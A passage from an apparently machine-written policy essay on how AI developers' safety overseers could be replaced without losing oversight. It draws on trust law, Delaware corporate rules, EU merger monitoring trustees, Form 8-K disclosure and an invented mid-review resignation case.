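Trustees who fill their own vacancies, as Anthropic's do, keep the choice away from managers. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Trust Appointments Sample Clauses* lets trustees appoint someone before an expected vacancy, with effect from the day it occurs, and gives the trustees in office, however few, all the powers in the meantime. A developer's trustees could also keep a list of agreed reserves, so that a sudden resignation doesn't lead to a months-long search. None of this addresses Fried and Reiter's worry, though, since trustees with poor judgment may well choose successors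 whose judgment is also poor.

Giving the choice back to whoever made the original appointment is risky because that party may do nothing. Voisin Law describes a trustee company that wanted to leave an employee benefit trust and could do so on 30 days' notice. The employer had the power to appoint a successor, but it ignored reminders and then dissolved. According to Informa Connect, the trustee remained responsible for holding the assets for some 180 people but could not use its powers, and it eventually asked a Jersey court to reappoint it. An AI developer that had just lost a troublesome safety chair would have a good motive for not naming a successor, which that employer did not obviously have.

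A court can step in when nobody else acts. Scotland's *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* lets a court appoint a trustee when a trust needs one or has no capable, traceable trustee, and a trust deed can't exclude this power. A disputed vacancy can take a long time to resolve. In March 2025, the representative of an estate asked the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) to fill the only director's seat at a foundation, after an alleged meeting had already chosen the same person. The court did not issue its opinion until April 2026.

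### Staying on until a successor arrives

Many charters and statutes avoid a gap by having the old overseer "hold over", or stay in the post after their term ends until a successor takes it. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 5. Banking § 1531. Directors*, which covers credit card banks, uses the standard wording that directors serve "until their successors have been duly chosen and qualified". Section 141(b) of Delaware's general corporate statute has a similar rule for other companies. Holding over applies only to expired terms, so a director who resigns or is voted out still leaves an empty seat.

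Non-renewal is much less effective when an overseer holds over, meaning she stays in office after her term ends until a successor is chosen. If a safety chair's term ends on 30 June and nobody has agreed on a replacement, she can still refuse a release on 1 July. The same rule lets people who favor the current chair keep her in office by blocking agreement on anyone else.

FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes a family company whose stockholders deadlocked at their 1998 meeting, so all nine directors stayed on as holdovers. During 1999 the five outside directors left, and only four siblings remained on the board. When two of them refused to attend the next meeting, the other two asked the Court of Chancery for a custodian, an outsider whom the court can appoint when stockholders fail to elect successors. Holding over kept the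 board running, but left it with only the directors who had a family stake in the dispute.

Trust law makes it harder for a trustee to leave without a successor. Charles Russell Speechlys warns that in England, the Trustee Act 1925 doesn't release a trustee unless a professional trust corporation or at least two individuals take over. Mourant's *Trustee 'held before court' pending replacement* describes a case in which the court kept a trustee in office until a replacement could be found and made it file its accounts with the court. The article also cites an Ontario ruling that removing a sole trustee without a successor is an extreme remedy.

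### The European Commission's monitoring trustees

The European Commission sometimes clears a merger only if the companies sell part of their business. Until the sale goes through, a monitoring trustee checks that they aren't letting that part decline or reading its confidential information. The companies propose, hire and pay the trustee, much as an AI developer picks and sometimes pays its evaluators. But only the Commission, not the companies, can give the trustee instructions.

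The European Commission (2021) publishes model texts for merging companies' commitments and for the trustee's contract, or mandate. In the December 2013 version, the companies have two weeks to propose a trustee. If the Commission rejects everyone they propose, they have a week to offer at least two more names. If it rejects those too, it nominates someone whom they must appoint. The companies also promise not to close the merger until a monitoring trustee is in place, so stalling would delay their own deal. The same procedure applies to a successor. Under a later explanatory note, which Moldova's competition authority reproduces in its *Tabel de concordanță* (Consiliul Concurenței, 2026), the companies should propose at least three candidates within one week.

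The companies can replace a trustee only if the trustee stops doing the job or for "any other good cause", such as a conflict of interest, and only with the Commission's prior approval. The Commission can also order a replacement after hearing both the trustee and the company. The text doesn't expressly give the trustee a hearing when the company asks for the change. An AI developer that copied the clause should add a hearing requirement for those cases, because they are the most likely to involve a pretext.

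A removed trustee may have to stay until a new one is in place and has received "a full hand over of all relevant information". A trustee who wants to leave early also needs good cause, must send the Commission a copy of the notice, and must stay until the handover is complete. The word "may" in the rule on removal is useful because it allows the immediate removal of a trustee who has, for example, been selling secrets.

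The trustee's job normally ends only when the Commission discharges them in writing. Even then, the Commission can require the trustee's reappointment if it turns out that the companies did not properly keep their commitments. Under a similar rule, an AI developer might have to bring back an evaluator whose contract had expired if an incident later cast doubt on the review.

Other terms also protect the trustee's independence. Members of the trustee's team need the Commission's approval to work for the companies during the mandate and for a year afterwards, a period the Commission can extend to three years. The confidentiality terms can't restrict what the trustee tells the Commission. The companies and the trustee can't amend the mandate without the Commission's approval, so the companies can't weaken these terms by offering the trustee a higher fee.

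The trustee arrangement in EU merger control works because the companies badly want their merger, and the European Commission can revoke a clearance or impose a large fine if they break their promises. No authority has comparable power over Anthropic's choice of evaluators. Replacements are also scarce. In *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, Vande Walle notes that only a handful of people and firms offer trustee services, and the market for evaluators of frontier AI models is about as small.

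The rules for replacing a trustee seem fairly settled. Forvis Mazars' *Divestiture Commitments under the EU Merger Regulation* lists the main changes in the revision that the European Commission published in February 2025, and none concerns replacing a trustee. Forvis Mazars has served as trustee in more than 100 cases, so it would have had reason to notice such a change. Most of these appointments last about a year, so the rules have few chances to fail. Similar oversight will get a longer test at the software company SAP, where a trustee will monitor the company's recent commitments for ten years, according to the Commission.

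### What a departing trustee still owes

The EU model keeps the old trustee at work until the handover, but the Uniform Trust Code narrows the old trustee's powers. Under section 707, a trustee who has resigned or been removed must promptly deliver the trust's property to whoever is entitled to it. Until then, the former trustee keeps a trustee's duties but only the powers needed to protect the property, unless a co-trustee remains or a court orders otherwise. Under section 812, the successor must take reasonable steps to make the former trustee hand over the property and to put right any breach it knows the former trustee committed.

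Delaware hasn't adopted the Code, so these sections wouldn't bind Anthropic's trustees, but the division suits a safety committee. A former chair could have a duty to keep the test records safe and explain them, but no power to approve the model.

Information is the most important thing an overseer hands to a successor, but handing over all of it can do harm. In *Moeller v. Superior Court* (1997), California's Supreme Court held that a new trustee takes control of the attorney-client privilege over legal advice the previous trustee received about running the trust. If the same rule applied to overseers, a new safety chair could read the legal advice the old chair had received about opposing the managers. The files might also name employees who had complained in confidence. If the managers had chosen the new chair, a complete handover could give them a list of their critics. Confidential reports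 should therefore go first to another independent committee member, who would ask the employees for permission before passing on their names.

### What a listed company has to disclose

A listed American company must report a director's departure on Form 8-K within four business days, as it must a change of auditors. Under Item 5.02 of the form, the company must explain the departure if the director was removed for cause, or if the director resigned or refused to stand again because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices that an executive officer knows about. It must give the date, the director's committee seats and a brief description of the disagreement that it believes contributed to the departure. It must also file any letter the director has written to it about the circumstances.

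The company must give the director a copy of its statement no later than the day it files, and a chance to reply in writing, saying whether the statement is right and, if not, what is wrong with it. The company then has two business days to file the reply.

For other departures, including removal without cause, the company only has to report the fact and the date, even if everyone on the board knows the removal followed a disagreement. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so if its Trust dismissed one of the directors it elects for supporting a delay, the company would have to report the departure but not the reason. The public would be more likely to learn of the disagreement if the director resigned in protest before being dismissed. Allowing removal only for cause would therefore improve disclosure as well as protect directors, because the company would have to explain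 each removal.

Item 5.02 doesn't cover trustees, or directors who lose a committee seat but stay on the board. It also doesn't list directors whom the board decides not to renominate.

Companies may also read the rule narrowly. In May 2006 Tom Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard over how its chair had investigated leaks by directors. The company reported his resignation without the reason, reasoning that he had quarrelled with the chair, not the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission decided in 2007 that the company should have disclosed the disagreement, and Hewlett-Packard settled without admitting the findings. By then Perkins had made his objections public.

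Private companies don't have to file Form 8-K unless they have registered securities or have otherwise taken on reporting duties, so OpenAI could lose a company director without telling the public. The Foundation's annual tax return lists its directors, but the return covering a director who left in March 2027 might not appear until late 2028, and it needn't include a reason for the departure. British private companies must report a director's departure to the public register within 14 days, but they don't have to give a reason.

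Confidentiality terms can hide why a director left, even at a listed company. A director might accept an agreed statement as part of a settlement and then write a letter confirming it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Directors usually have lawyers and more bargaining power than employees, but a former safety chair facing a long lawsuit might still sign such an agreement.

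American securities rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they don't guarantee that a departing overseer can talk to the next one. A charter could guarantee this by adapting the EU mandate so that no confidentiality agreement limits what a departing overseer tells a successor or the rest of the committee.

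### An invented case: a chair lost halfway through a review

Suppose a listed developer's safety committee has five members and begins a six-week review of a new model on Monday 3 May 2027. On 24 May the chair resigns because managers won't give her the results of an internal test. The company must file its account of the disagreement by Friday 28 May. The chair and two colleagues had opposed releasing the model, so the remaining four members are split two to two.

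The outcome then depends on the committee's voting rule. By default in Delaware, a majority of a committee's serving members is enough for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. If all four members attend and split two to two, a motion to approve the release fails. If one opponent is absent, it passes two to one. A charter can prevent this by requiring three approvals even when a seat is vacant.

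The committee also needs to know what the chair was working on.

| What must pass on | What the successor needs | Who decides meanwhile | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vetoes | Each one in writing, with the reason and the result that would lift it | The deputy, with two other members | The veto stays in force |
| Incident files | Full reports, with the names of confidential sources only if they agree | The deputy, who also takes new reports | The files stay sealed from managers |
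| Evaluation evidence | The raw test records and an unchanged copy of the version tested | The deputy and the outside evaluator | The company must keep everything |
| Access rights | Accounts, attendance at meetings and contact with evaluators, all tied to the office instead of the person | The deputy | The deputy's access starts when the chair's ends |

As in a removal case, the overseers should name the deputy in advance. Delaware law lets a board name alternate committee members, so a developer could arrange this without creating a new kind of post. The former chair would answer questions for 30 days, at the company's expense, but wouldn't vote.

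If the company followed the EU timetable, it would propose candidates by 31 May. An approving authority that took a week would reply by 7 June, and the new chair could start by 14 June, the day the review was due to end. With three weeks to read the files, the committee would vote around 5 July. That three-week delay would give managers a reason not to drive out a chair halfway through a review.

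An overseer could exploit the same delay by resigning near the end of every review, or by persuading colleagues to resign one after another. The deputy should therefore be able to finish the review if no successor has started by 5 July. The release would still need three approvals, so the deputy couldn't authorize it alone, but a company that had proposed suitable candidates on time wouldn't have to wait indefinitely.

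Keeping every veto in force protects the public only from models still awaiting approval. If a model already in use starts causing harm on 25 May, while the chair's post is vacant, no one can order the company to switch it off, and the harm continues. The deputy would need the power to order a shutdown from the day the chair resigns.
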